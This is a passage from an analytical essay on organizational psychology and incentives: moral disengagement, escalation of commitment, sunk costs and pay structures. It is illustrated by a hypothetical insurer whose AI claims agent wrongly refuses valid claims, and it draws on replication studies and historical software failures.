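Participants with generic stories hardly changed what they did. Their average time on the task rose from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes, and they found an average of 0.3 new categories of harm. For those with more striking stories, the average time rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes, and they found an average of 1.4 new categories.

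One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that the field's societal harms were very low. They called a story "very implausible", but then conceded that the system might work less well for code not written in English, and said they had not known that such things counted as responsible AI.

People who were using "it doesn't apply to us" to protect themselves from guilt would probably not have given it up after a few minutes' reading. But it was easier for participants to change their minds in the experiment, because they had no launch to delay and no manager in the room. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, since they all did the unaided task first, although the group with generic stories had just as much practice. The result suggests a simple step the insurer could try before anyone questions the engineer's motives. Her manager could ask her to read the complete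 file of one patient whom the agent wrongly refused.

### Developers who regret one project and would build the next

Moral disengagement does not explain everything, because many developers who build harmful things feel bad about it. Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025) reports the full results of a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area. Over half had regretted a project's social impact. Asked what they would do under pressure, 74% said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedoms, and the other 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

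Miklian and Hoelscher report the two answers separately, but if at least 50% regretted a project and 74% would build the feature, at least 24% of the sample must have given both answers. About 80% of respondents also agreed that software developers face ethical issues in their work.

It is even harder to argue that developers at small startups distort the consequences of their work. Thirty-eight percent of them were working on a product they believed was having a net negative effect on society, compared with 11% at large firms. Startups made up only 15% of the sample, so that 38% is roughly 24 people.

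Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty, or a belief that someone else would build the feature anyway. That belief may sometimes be a sound reason to comply. A developer who complies because of job pressure may have good moral standards but be afraid to act on them. Teaching that developer about moral disengagement would achieve little.

The survey doesn't refute Bandura, however, because his mechanisms remove guilt in advance. An excuse that works during development can stop working once the harm is visible. Ogunfowora and colleagues found across the research they pooled that people who disengage more expect less guilt beforehand but report more guilt and shame after misconduct. The greater guilt afterward may be partly because they commit more misconduct. Either way, a developer's regret about a finished project is poor evidence of what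 they felt while building it.

The sample was not representative, and people may not act under pressure as they say they would. Still, given the regret and the startup figures, disengagement is unlikely to be the only reason developers carry on.

### Whether the excuse comes first

An excuse can cause a decision only if it comes first. *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees' Behavior* notes that moral disengagement can operate automatically and in advance, so that people never perceive the conflict with their standards, or it can be a rationalization afterward.

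The studies by Moore and colleagues don't settle whether excuses more often come before misconduct or after it. In the first group of undergraduates, the researchers measured disengagement a month before they asked about cheating, lying and stealing, but they asked how often the students had ever done these things, so much of the misconduct probably came before the questionnaire. The fax and blame decisions did come afterwards, but they were exercises that affected no real person. To show that excuses cause conduct, researchers would have to make an excuse harder to use for some randomly chosen people and see whether they behaved better, which none of the five studies did.

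What the insurer should do depends on which came first, the engineer's silence or her belief that the refusals are the supplier's problem. If she doesn't report the refusals because of that belief, making her the named owner of the error rate should change her behaviour. But if she first decides to keep quiet because she is worried about her job, and thinks of the supplier only when her conscience bothers her, she will find another excuse when she is made the owner. The belief and the silence can also reinforce each other, since an excuse she invents after one launch will be ready before the next.

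Janardhanan proposes that a conflict between a person's job and conscience can lead to moral outrage as well as to disengagement. The response depends on factors such as how central morality is to the person's self-image, how serious the issue is, what the person stands to gain or lose, and how ethical the leadership and climate are. So two engineers on the same team could learn of the same 300 refusals, and one might become the team's loudest critic while the other decides that the problem isn't her responsibility.

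### The rival account

The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam have a different explanation of why people take part in harm. They argue that people often carry on because they identify with the person leading the work and believe in its purpose. They call this engaged followership. These followers have no guilt to suppress, because they think they are doing the right thing.

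The account comes from their reinterpretation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram thought they had come to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter's wishes, which is close to what Bandura called displacement of responsibility.

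Haslam and Reicher point to the four set phrases the experimenter used when volunteers hesitated. In one, he told them that the experiment required them to continue, and in the last, that they had no other choice. If people were simply obeying orders, the last phrase should have worked best, but in a partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, nobody who heard it went on. Only people who had already resisted three times heard that phrase, which weakens the evidence, so Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney ran a milder version in which each participant heard only one of the four. The appeal to the experiment worked best, and the last phrase, a direct order, worked worst.

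They also found comments in Milgram's archive from volunteers who said they were glad to have helped science. But the volunteers wrote these after Milgram's team had told them that the shocks were fake and that their contribution was valuable, so their gladness may have come from that explanation.

Engaged followership fits many AI projects well. A team at the insurer that believes it is freeing patients from weeks of waiting doesn't need to be ordered to launch. On this account, the most committed members would be the slowest to object, and a manager who wanted to keep them building would talk about the patients who get paid quickly. If displacement of responsibility were the explanation instead, the least committed members would carry on most easily, because they could blame whoever gave the instructions.

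The account fits less well for developers who already think their product does net harm, or who were unsure at the time whether they were doing the right thing. It also overlaps with moral justification, since both involve a greater good. The difference is whether the belief in the mission came first or people adopted it to quiet a doubt, which is hard to establish even by asking them.

Both accounts probably describe some people. In *Exploring the Antecedents of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior (UPB)*, Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) pooled data from 20,957 people on misconduct meant to benefit the employer, which is closer to the insurer's case than padding expenses is. They found that moral disengagement and identification with the organization and with supervisors were among the factors involved.

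One practical way to tell whether engineers identify with the mission or with the company is to show them evidence that the mission is failing the people it is meant to help. Engineers who identify with helping patients should be disturbed to learn that 300 patients a week are wrongly going unpaid. Those who identify mainly with the company or its founder may defend the launch anyway.

### Using the mechanisms in a team review

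The eight mechanisms are most useful as a list of claims to check. Before a launch, the team can write down each known fault and the reason for accepting it. A reviewer who did not build the system then asks what would have to be true for that reason to be good.

| Reason | When it is sound |
|---|---|
| It serves a greater good | The benefit really depends on launching before the fix, and people who speak for patients accept the trade |
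| It is just noise | An outsider who hears the description understands that sick people will go unpaid |
| Others are worse | The comparison is with what these patients would otherwise get, such as the clerks' decisions |
| A superior approved it | The superior knew the error rate and what it does to patients |
| The whole team is responsible | One named person has the fault, and has time to fix it |
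| People can appeal | Most of the patients whom the agent wrongly refuses do appeal, and soon get their money |
| Claimants are scroungers | Never, for these refusals, because every one is a claim that the insurer ought to pay |
| They filled in the form badly | The form is clear, and a careful clerk could not have worked out what the patient meant |

These claims are often quick to check. The engineer said that patients can appeal, but if 10% of the 300 patients refused each week do so and 80% of those win, the insurer corrects 24 refusals and the other 276 patients get nothing. The engineer was right that an appeals process exists, but it hardly reduces the harm.

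A reason can also pass the check and still justify less than people want it to. Suppose the clerks wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, or 500 a week. Launching the agent would then spare 200 people a week from a wrong refusal. That is a strong reason to launch it, but it doesn't justify leaving the remaining 300 wrong refusals unfixed.

The review works better if it treats a bad reason as a fault in the team's information. Fida (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, emphasizes that moral disengagement is social and organizational as well as personal. If five of the eight engineers call the refusals "noise", they probably got the word from a dashboard or a slide. Somebody can change the label to "patients wrongly refused this week" in a few minutes. Changing the label may be a good place to start, because Ogunfowora and colleagues found that euphemistic labelling had a stronger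 effect on misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility, though they had few studies to draw on.

Managers should not use the eight-item questionnaire to screen staff. It predicts too little about any one person, and applicants can easily see which answers look good.

A reviewer who has learned the eight mechanisms will start hearing them everywhere, and should be careful about what to conclude from them. Suppose the reviewer thinks an engineer is equally likely to be making an excuse or giving an honest reason. Suppose also that 80% of people making excuses would say "the head of claims approved it", as would 60% of people for whom it is true and relevant. After hearing the sentence, the reviewer should raise the chance of an excuse from 50% to about 57%. The words alone are very weak evidence, because honest people say them nearly as often.

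A reviewer can learn more from how someone responds when their reason fails. If the engineer learns that few patients appeal and asks what else the team could do, she probably meant what she said. If she immediately switches to the clerks' error rate, and then to the badly completed forms, she may have decided on the launch before she had a reason for it. She may still be right about the clerks, so the reviewer has to check that claim too.

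Sometimes the check confirms what the engineer said. The reviewer might ask the head of claims and learn that he had seen the 3% figure, understood that it meant 300 patients a week, and arranged for a clerk to read every refusal before the letter went out. In that case he had accepted responsibility, and the engineer was not displacing it when she said he had approved the launch.

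## Why a failing project keeps its money and its people

Even if the insurer's engineer feels responsible for the wrong refusals and says so, the people who control the money may keep funding the project. This is called escalation of commitment, and most research on it concerns projects that are bad for the organization paying for them. At the insurer, escalation can also hurt patients, because a project that nobody is willing to stop will probably be launched.

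### When the insurer should stop

Suppose the insurer has spent $6 million on its claims agent, and its managers accept that the agent isn't good enough to launch. Finishing it properly would cost another $3 million and has a 40% chance of success. The agent would be worth $5 million to the insurer if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The expected benefit is 40% of $5 million, or $2 million, which is $1 million less than the remaining cost, so the insurer should stop.

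The $6 million is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover, so the answer would be the same if the insurer had spent $600,000 or $60 million. Continuing would make sense only if the chance of success were above 60% or the remaining cost were below $2 million.

Indifferent leaders can also launch the agent as it is. That costs nothing more, and because they track only handling time, the launch will look like a success. If each of the 15,600 wrong refusals a year cost a patient $200, patients would lose about $3.1 million a year, which the insurer's calculation would leave out. So a manager who can't bear to stop the project and can't get another $3 million has a strong reason to launch a faulty agent.

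### Staw's experiment and what survived of it

Barry Staw reported the classic experiment on escalation in 1976. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make investment decisions for a hypothetical company with falling profits. Some chose which of its two divisions would get an extra $10 million. The others read that a different financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered while the other declined further, or declined further while the other recovered. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured how much went to the one that had received the first $10 million.

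Participants in Staw's study gave a division the most money, $13.07 million, when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw argued that they were trying to justify their earlier decision.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment online with 400 people and nearly identical materials. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the division chosen first.

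| Who chose it, and how it did | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, and it did badly | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| The participant, and it did well | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else, and it did badly | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else, and it did well | 8.35 | 9.02 |

People in the replication still gave a division more money if they had picked it themselves. But they gave it less if it had done badly, and in that case most of the $20 million went to the other division. Picking the division themselves added $1.42 million to its funding after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones, so it did not make people especially generous to failures. Dhanda and colleagues call this partial support for Staw.

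Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) found that their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to divisions that had done well, and that it made no difference who had made the first choice. They left out a step in which Staw's participants briefly justified that choice in writing, which may have made Staw's participants feel more committed to it.

Participants therefore favored their own choices in only one of the two replications, and neither replication reproduced the result that made the experiment famous. It is also debatable whether giving money to the weaker division was a mistake, because nobody told the participants what return to expect from either division.

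### Sunk costs

There is better evidence that past spending influences people. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a similar plane that was faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the research money to finish the plane. Other students considered the same plane and competitor, but their company had not yet spent anything. Only 10 of those 60 students (17%) would have put $1 million into the plane.

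Students whose company had already invested also gave the finished plane a higher chance of financial success, 41% on average against 34% among the others. That gap seems too small to explain the difference between 85% and 17%. Arkes and Blumer concluded that people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful.

In a field experiment, a university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, and those with either discount used about 3.3. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. This suggests that the influence of a sunk cost fades, but the evidence is fairly weak because the analysis included only 54 people.

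Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, a $100 trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. About a third made the sunk-cost error of choosing the $100 trip, and economics students who had studied sunk costs that term were no less likely to make it than the others.

Later studies with real stakes have found smaller or contradictory effects. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse lottery, and people's general reluctance to part with what they own explained only about a third of this. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories and did the reverse in a task with real decisions. Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the psychology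 of waste*, replicated two of three later studies by Arkes on people's dislike of waste.

So sunk costs influence some people some of the time, and the very large effect in the radar-plane story is probably a poor guide to its size in real companies. The students' plane was also nearly finished as well as expensive, so they may have wanted to complete it whatever it had cost.

### Four explanations for the sponsor's decision

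A project's sponsor, the executive who proposed it and controls its budget, usually has the most influence over whether it survives. Researchers have offered four main reasons why a sponsor might spend the extra $3 million.

**Self-justification.** The sponsor approved the first $6 million, and stopping would mean admitting to herself and her colleagues that she was wrong. This explanation rested mainly on Staw's original result, so it is weaker than it used to be. But Schultze (2012) reports two experiments in which people who had started a course of action evaluated information about it with a bias towards reinvesting, and this bias partly explained why they escalated. The sponsor may therefore sincerely find the same test results more encouraging than an outsider would.

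**Loss framing.** According to psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people who feel they are already losing will take risks to avoid a certain loss. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a gamble that might win some of the money back looks attractive. The sponsor sees stopping as a certain loss of $6 million. If the project continues, the sponsor has a 40% chance of losing only $4 million ($9 million spent and $5 million gained) and a 60% chance of losing $9 million.

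This effect is too weak to explain the insurer's case by itself. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, a stronger effect than Kahneman and Tversky estimated. Stopping then causes 2.45 units of pain (√6), and continuing causes 2.6 on average (0.4 × √4 + 0.6 × √9), so the sponsor should still prefer to stop. She would continue only if the chance of success were above about 55%, compared with 60% for someone who ignored the past. Under prospect theory, people also especially dislike certain losses, which could push her further toward continuing. Even so, framing should matter most when the decision is close.

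**Nearness to completion.** People try harder to reach a goal as they get closer to it, and finishing can become a goal in itself. The sponsor may want to finish the agent because it feels nearly done, even if nobody needs it any more. Sunk costs usually grow as a project nears completion, so it is hard to tell which matters more, and experiments have given conflicting results.

The sponsor may know that the project is a bad investment and continue because stopping would damage her reputation and her career. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut modeled this in 1989. In their model, some managers have better information about projects than others, and employers will pay more for managers they believe are well informed. A manager chooses a project and later learns privately that it was the wrong choice. Switching would be best for the firm, but she carries on because switching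 would reveal that her original information was poor.

Abandoning a project can reveal a lot about a manager's judgment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all managers are good judges of projects. Good judges pick a bad project 20% of the time, and poor judges do so 60% of the time. Out of 100 managers, 10 good judges and 30 poor ones will have a bad project. An employer who sees a manager abandon a project should lower the estimated chance that she is a good judge from 50% to 25%. If every manager with a bad project carries on, continuing reveals nothing, and the estimate stays at 50% until the project visibly fails.

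The same reasoning applies to the insurer's sponsor. If she stops the project, people will certainly see a failure, whereas if she continues, there is a 40% chance that nobody ever will. Even if the agent works, the insurer will have spent $9 million for a benefit of $5 million, but a working system looks like a success. Suppose a visible failure would cost her $100,000 in future earnings, and her bonus falls by 1% of whatever the insurer loses.

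| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to her reputation | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected cut in her bonus from the insurer's extra $1 million loss | $0 | $10,000 |
| Her total expected loss | $100,000 | $70,000 |

She gains $30,000 by continuing, and the insurer loses $1 million. She is not making a mistake, so teaching her about sunk costs would not change her decision. Even if a later, larger failure would hurt her more, she would still continue unless it cost her more than $150,000.

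The model works only if the manager knows something her superiors don't. If the board had also seen the 40% estimate, it would already know she had chosen badly, and carrying on would hide nothing. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) describes a laboratory test of this idea by Paul Harrison and Adrian Harrell. Participants were more likely to continue a doubtful project if they believed they had private information about its prospects and that stopping would damage their reputation.

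A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled about 35 years of escalation research and supports parts of several explanations. People escalated more when they had sunk costs, were personally responsible for the original decision, were close to finishing, or had interests that differed from their employer's. The meta-analysis predates both replications of Staw's experiment, and averages from published studies tend to be too high when researchers don't publish null results.

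### How often software projects escalate

Keil and colleagues surveyed US information systems auditors to find out how common escalation was outside the laboratory. They sent out 2,231 questionnaires and received 579 replies. Auditors usually have less at stake in a project than its managers do, and they see many projects. The researchers counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources past the point where the auditor thought the organization should have stopped or redirected it.

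The 361 most experienced respondents said that an average of 1.92 of their last five projects (38%) had escalated. Across their whole careers, they put the figure at 30%. Escalation lasted 21 months on average.

| | Escalated projects | Smooth projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Average budget overrun, where there was one | 156% | 18% |
| Average schedule overrun, where there was one | 133% | 22% |

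The estimate of 30% to 40% could be too high, because companies may send auditors to projects already in trouble. It could also be too low if companies that employ such auditors manage their projects unusually well. The projects are at least 25 years old.

Keil and colleagues then tested which explanation best separated escalated projects from smooth ones. Auditors reported what the key decision-maker had said and done, such as claiming the project was too close to finished to stop, or hiding bad news from top management. The researchers built a statistical model for each explanation, included project size in every model, and tested the models on 80 projects they had set aside.

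| Explanation | Escalated projects identified correctly | Smooth projects identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to completion | 72% | 81% |
| Reputation and private information | 68% | 60% |
| Self-justification | 87% | 43% |
| Sunk cost, as a sign of loss framing | 83% | 38% |

The model based on nearness to completion was best at telling escalated projects from smooth ones. The self-justification and sunk-cost models correctly identified more of the escalated projects, but they also misclassified most of the smooth ones as escalated. All four models were modest predictors. About 73% of the projects in the sample had escalated, so labelling every project "escalated" would have been right about 73% of the time. The completion model was right 75% of the time but, unlike that blanket label, it also correctly classified most of the smooth projects.

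The comparison also favours nearness to completion for reasons that have little to do with why projects continue. The smooth projects had gone so well that the auditor never thought of stopping them. Nobody needs to argue that such a project has come too far to quit, so the argument may be more a sign of trouble than a reason for continuing. A better test would compare troubled projects that organizations continued with troubled projects that they stopped. Keil and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that one theory is superior, partly because an auditor can't directly observe a manager's need for self-justification.

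### The engineer who carries on

Most of this research is about sponsors, or about people playing that role in experiments. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, points out that most participants in escalation experiments were not project managers or people who regularly make decisions about projects. The insurer's engineer is in a position even less like the one the experiments study. She didn't choose the project or spend the $6 million, and she can't stop it by resigning, because seven colleagues will carry on.

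Some of the findings may still apply to her. Arkes and Blumer asked another group about the radar plane, this time describing the airline in the third person so that people judged it as outsiders. Thirty-seven of 58 (64%) still thought it should finish the plane. That is lower than the 85% among people who imagined themselves as the airline's president, but it suggests that people can care about money that someone else wasted. According to *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, earlier studies had suggested this without testing it on actual behaviour.

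An engineer invests mostly time, and researchers have suspected that people find time easier to write off than money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated the best-known study of this question in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023). Chambers judged the results mixed in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker* (2023), so it is unclear how strongly two years of work on the agent would tie the engineer to it.

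A programmer may contribute more to escalation through her estimates. Keil and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which programmers' estimates of the work completed rise steadily to 90% and then hardly move. Teams have reported a project as 90% complete for half its duration.

The insurer has spent $6 million of the $9 million the agent will need. If the engineers report that it is 90% complete, the sponsor will infer a total cost of about $6.7 million, with about $0.7 million left to spend. Spending that for an expected benefit of $2 million is clearly worthwhile. An unbiased sponsor could approve it, then hear that the agent is 95% complete and approve more. Outsiders would think the sponsor was throwing good money after bad, but the error was in the estimate. Some such estimates are honest mistakes, and others come from people reluctant to pass on bad news.

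An engineer can also keep working on a project that she expects to fail without raising her doubts with management. She gets her salary either way, and someone else decides whether to fund the project. Her staying doesn't show that she expects it to succeed, so an auditor who wants to know whether it should continue should ask her privately what remains to be done, how long it will take and how likely it is to work.

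### How far this applies to AI projects

None of these experiments or surveys was about AI, and in AI projects early failure may be a poor guide to the final result. An agent may perform badly for months because of one fault in how it receives documents, then improve sharply once someone fixes it. The supplier of the underlying language model may also release a better one. Leaders may therefore be right to continue after a bad test.

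Continuing a project after bad news does not prove that someone made a mistake. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) built a simulation of resource decisions that produces what looks like escalation, although nobody in it makes a decision error. A fairer test of the decision is whether someone with no history in the project would pay the remaining cost today for what it is likely to deliver.

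If early results are unreliable, the insurer should try to buy better information before it commits the full $3 million. Suppose the first $500,000 pays for a pilot that shows whether the agent can work, and there is a 40% chance that it can. If it can, the insurer spends the other $2.5 million and gets $5 million; otherwise it stops.

| Option | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Stop now | $0 |
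| Commit the full $3 million | Lose $1 million |
| Run the pilot, then decide (0.4 × $2.5 million − $0.5 million) | Gain $0.5 million |

Even if the pilot gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the agent can work, the expected gain is still $250,000. But the pilot is worth paying for only if the sponsor will stop after a bad result. If she would continue regardless, the insurer is committing the full $3 million and should expect to lose $1 million.

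The prospect of a better model is usually a reason to wait before spending more. If a new model next year would raise the chance of success from 40% to 70%, the expected benefit would rise to $3.5 million, which would justify the $3 million needed to finish the agent. The insurer can pause the project until then and see whether the model is that much better. If it spends the $3 million now, it may pay for work that the new model makes unnecessary. Rapid progress can also produce a rival product better than the finished agent, as in the story of the radar plane.

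"The next model will fix it" is an unusually convenient reason to continue, because there is always a next model. The sponsor should have to say which fault she expects the next model to fix, by when, and what she will do if it doesn't.

### Getting a project stopped

Denver's new airport, which *Cutting Your Losses* in MIT Sloan Management Review describes in detail, is the best-known case of an organization that got out of a failing software project. In April 1992 the city signed a $175.6 million contract for an automated baggage system serving the whole airport. The system would use 3,100 independent carts to take any bag to any destination in under 15 minutes. The airport was due to open in October 1993, but construction problems and then the baggage system delayed it.

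In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. It went so badly that staff had to stop, and the reporters saw piles of clothes lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely. At first he stood by the system and said the airport would not open until he had seen it work. As the costs of delay mounted, his priority shifted from finishing the baggage system to opening the airport. The city turned to ordinary tugs and carts, and the airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and nearly $2 billion over budget. Two concourses used the manual system, and one kept a smaller, partly automated version.

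The article divides the process into four stages, in which leaders recognize the problem, re-examine the project, look for an alternative and carry out an exit. Webb's alternative seems to have mattered a great deal, because it let him abandon the system and still deliver an airport. The public test probably helped too. Once reporters had seen the ruined luggage, continuing could no longer hide the failure, and hiding it is the main reason to continue in the reputation model.

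Outside reviewers can report bad news that insiders won't, but leaders may ignore it. California hired a contractor in 1992 to build a statewide child-support system for $75.5 million. In January 1997 an independent firm concluded that the project's problems would probably never be solved. The state cancelled the project ten months later, and estimates of the final cost ran as high as $345 million.

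Reviewers also need to be independent. The London Stock Exchange spent years on Taurus, a system for settling share trades electronically. In August 1991 the consultants Coopers & Lybrand reviewed it and concluded that it was still feasible but would be a year late. Peter Rawlins, the exchange's chief executive, later recalled that a full-time Coopers partner had been overseeing the project. The exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993 after spending more than £80 million, and firms in the City of London had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it.

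**A change of manager** should help end a failing project if the old manager is protecting her reputation, because her successor can blame her for the failure. Chulkov, in *Economic studies in project escalation and project selection*, found that companies were significantly more likely to discontinue operations after top executives left. But executives may leave because they see a failure coming, so their departure may not be the cause. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2022 experimental study of whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation, and records the result as mixed.

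Taurus shows how a new manager can fail to stop a project. Rawlins doubted it when he arrived in November 1989 and raised his concerns, but budgets had already been approved and committees were in place, and he decided there was little he could do. He took more than three years to end it. A new manager probably needs to be given explicit authority to stop the project and asked to review it within the first few weeks.

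**Criteria set in advance** have some direct experimental support. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, people who planned beforehand to stop and think at a critical point were less likely to stick to a failing course of action (Doerflinger, 2017). Keil and colleagues recommend setting cost and schedule limits at the outset that trigger a decision to end or redirect the project. Their survey did not test this, but the recommendation fits the evidence on completion, because people set such limits before the project is close to completion.

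Before the pilot, the insurer could commit in writing to end the project unless, by a certain date, the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 8 of 400 valid claims. Someone other than the sponsor should run the test. Strict limits will sometimes end a project that would have succeeded, and that mistake is easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits the project would have brought. Managers may also overcorrect for their last mistake. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted too long on an earlier project affected later escalation differently from having given up too soon.

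Less evidence supports the popular advice to hold managers accountable for how they reach a decision instead of for the result. That advice comes largely from a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Staw. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the experiment, in 2021, which failed even though the researchers followed the original as closely as they could.

Clear figures may do more, since Meyer cites research showing that escalation is not a problem when decision-makers have clear-cut financial information. The insurer's board could ask every month for the remaining cost, the chance of success and the benefit, with the money already spent on a separate page. The engineers who do the work should supply the first two numbers directly.

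The insurer can also reduce the sponsor's loss from stopping. In the example, she continues because stopping costs her $100,000 and continuing costs her $70,000. If the promise of another project of the same standing reduced her loss from stopping to $50,000, she would stop. The promise should apply only if she reports the problem early. Otherwise, she could start poor projects without risk.

The eight engineers need a similar assurance. If they expect to lose their jobs when the project ends, they will probably keep giving optimistic estimates of the remaining work, so the insurer should decide where they will go next before it asks them how much is left to do.

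## What pay, promotion and job security reward

The insurer's engineer may know about the wrong refusals, feel responsible for them and not care about the $6 million already spent, yet still keep quiet. Her employer pays and promotes her for other work, and could dismiss her if she makes trouble. If that is why she keeps quiet, changing what she gains or loses by speaking up might help a lot, whereas showing her another patient's file will do little.

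### When the employer measures only one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs that have several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the tests.

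Suppose the engineer has two tasks, shipping features and finding wrong refusals. The argument then goes like this:

1. She can divide her time as she likes, and only the total number of hours tires her. She is content to work up to 40 hours a week without extra pay.
2. The insurer values both tasks but can measure only the features, so it pays her a salary plus a bonus for feature work.
3. She considers where to spend her next hour. If the bonus is *a* and the burden of another hour is *c*, the hour is worth *a − c* to her if she spends it on features and *−c* if she spends it on refusals.
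4. Features win whenever the bonus is above zero, so she spends all her time on them.
5. Without a bonus she is indifferent between the tasks, and will divide her time however her manager asks.

If one of a job's two tasks is essential but unmeasured, the employer does best to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure the other task perfectly. Earlier models could not easily explain why so many employers pay flat salaries.

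Most engineers care which task they do, so the shift is usually more gradual. Suppose the engineer gets satisfaction worth $10 from an hour of feature work. Finding wrong refusals is worth $50 an hour to her at first, and $4 less with each hour she spends on it that week. She finds six wrong refusals an hour and works 40 hours a week across both tasks.

| Bonus per hour of feature work | Hours on features | Hours finding wrong refusals | Wrong refusals found per week |
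|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| $20 | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The $20 bonus gives the insurer five more hours of feature work. It also costs patients $6,000 a week, at $200 for each wrong refusal. The engineer still thinks the refusals matter, and nobody has told her to ignore them.

A field experiment in Chinese factories supports the basic prediction. Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka reported in 2018 that workers who could earn a bonus for quantity produced more, but at lower quality. The effect was stronger for workers whose normal pay was a flat wage.

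The employer in the model wants both tasks done, so a bonus for features does not prove that leaders are indifferent. It would be better evidence of indifference if they kept the bonus after seeing the table.

Leaders who want the wrong refusals found can measure the neglected task, for example by having clerks check a random sample of refusals each week. They can also reduce the feature bonus or reserve ten hours a week for the search. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also supports giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The insurer could pay a tester a flat salary to look for wrong refusals and keep the bonus for the people who ship features.

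A separate tester also needs the power to stop a launch. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes a 2023 study of people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. Product teams often consulted them too close to launch. The ethics staff could not require important fixes, so they had to rely on persuasion, which worked with some teams but not others.

### Why a prevented failure earns little credit

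Most software engineers work for promotions, raises and better job offers rather than a bonus per feature. Those promotions, raises and offers depend on how capable other people think they are. Holmstrom modeled these career concerns in a paper first published in 1982.

In his model, a worker's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they base next year's pay on their estimate of ability. Working harder this year raises output, which makes the worker look more able and raises future pay. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so their estimates are right on average. But a worker who eases off will look less able than she is, so everyone keeps working hard.

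Junior engineers have the most to gain from work that other people can see, because employers know the least about their ability. Suppose ability and luck vary equally between engineers, and a new engineer's work in her first year is worth $10,000 more than expected. Employers will attribute half of that to ability and raise their estimate of her value by $5,000 a year. After nine years of results, the same surprise would raise their estimate by only about $900.

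A prevented failure is hard to see, because a launch without problems looks the same whether somebody removed a fault or there never was one. Suppose half of all engineers are strong, and one system in ten has a serious fault. Strong engineers find the fault before launch 80% of the time, and other engineers find it 40% of the time. Any missed fault causes a visible failure.

| What the employer sees | Chance that the engineer is strong |
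|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A launch without problems | 51% |
| A launch that visibly fails | 25% |
| A written record that she found a serious fault before launch | 67% |

An engineer who finds a fault and quietly fixes it gets almost no credit. If strong engineers ship a feature early 80% of the time and others do so 40% of the time, she gets as much credit for recording the fault as she would for shipping a feature early.

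Fear of a visible failure can still make an engineer careful, because such a failure would halve her employer's estimate of her. But the insurer's wrong refusals are not visible, and the launch will look like a success even if the agent refuses 300 valid claims a week. She loses nothing by leaving the fault alone, but everyone will notice if she misses a deadline because she was looking for it.

Voters seem to reward politicians in much the same way. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

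An auditor can check what a company rewards by reading its last ten or so successful promotion cases. If they all list launches and none mentions a fault found or a release delayed, staff have probably noticed that launches get people promoted. But rewarding engineers for finding faults may lead them to exaggerate small ones or let a problem grow so they can be seen rescuing the project. Someone outside the team should judge how serious each fault was and whether its finder could have caught it earlier.

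### What engineers say about their incentives

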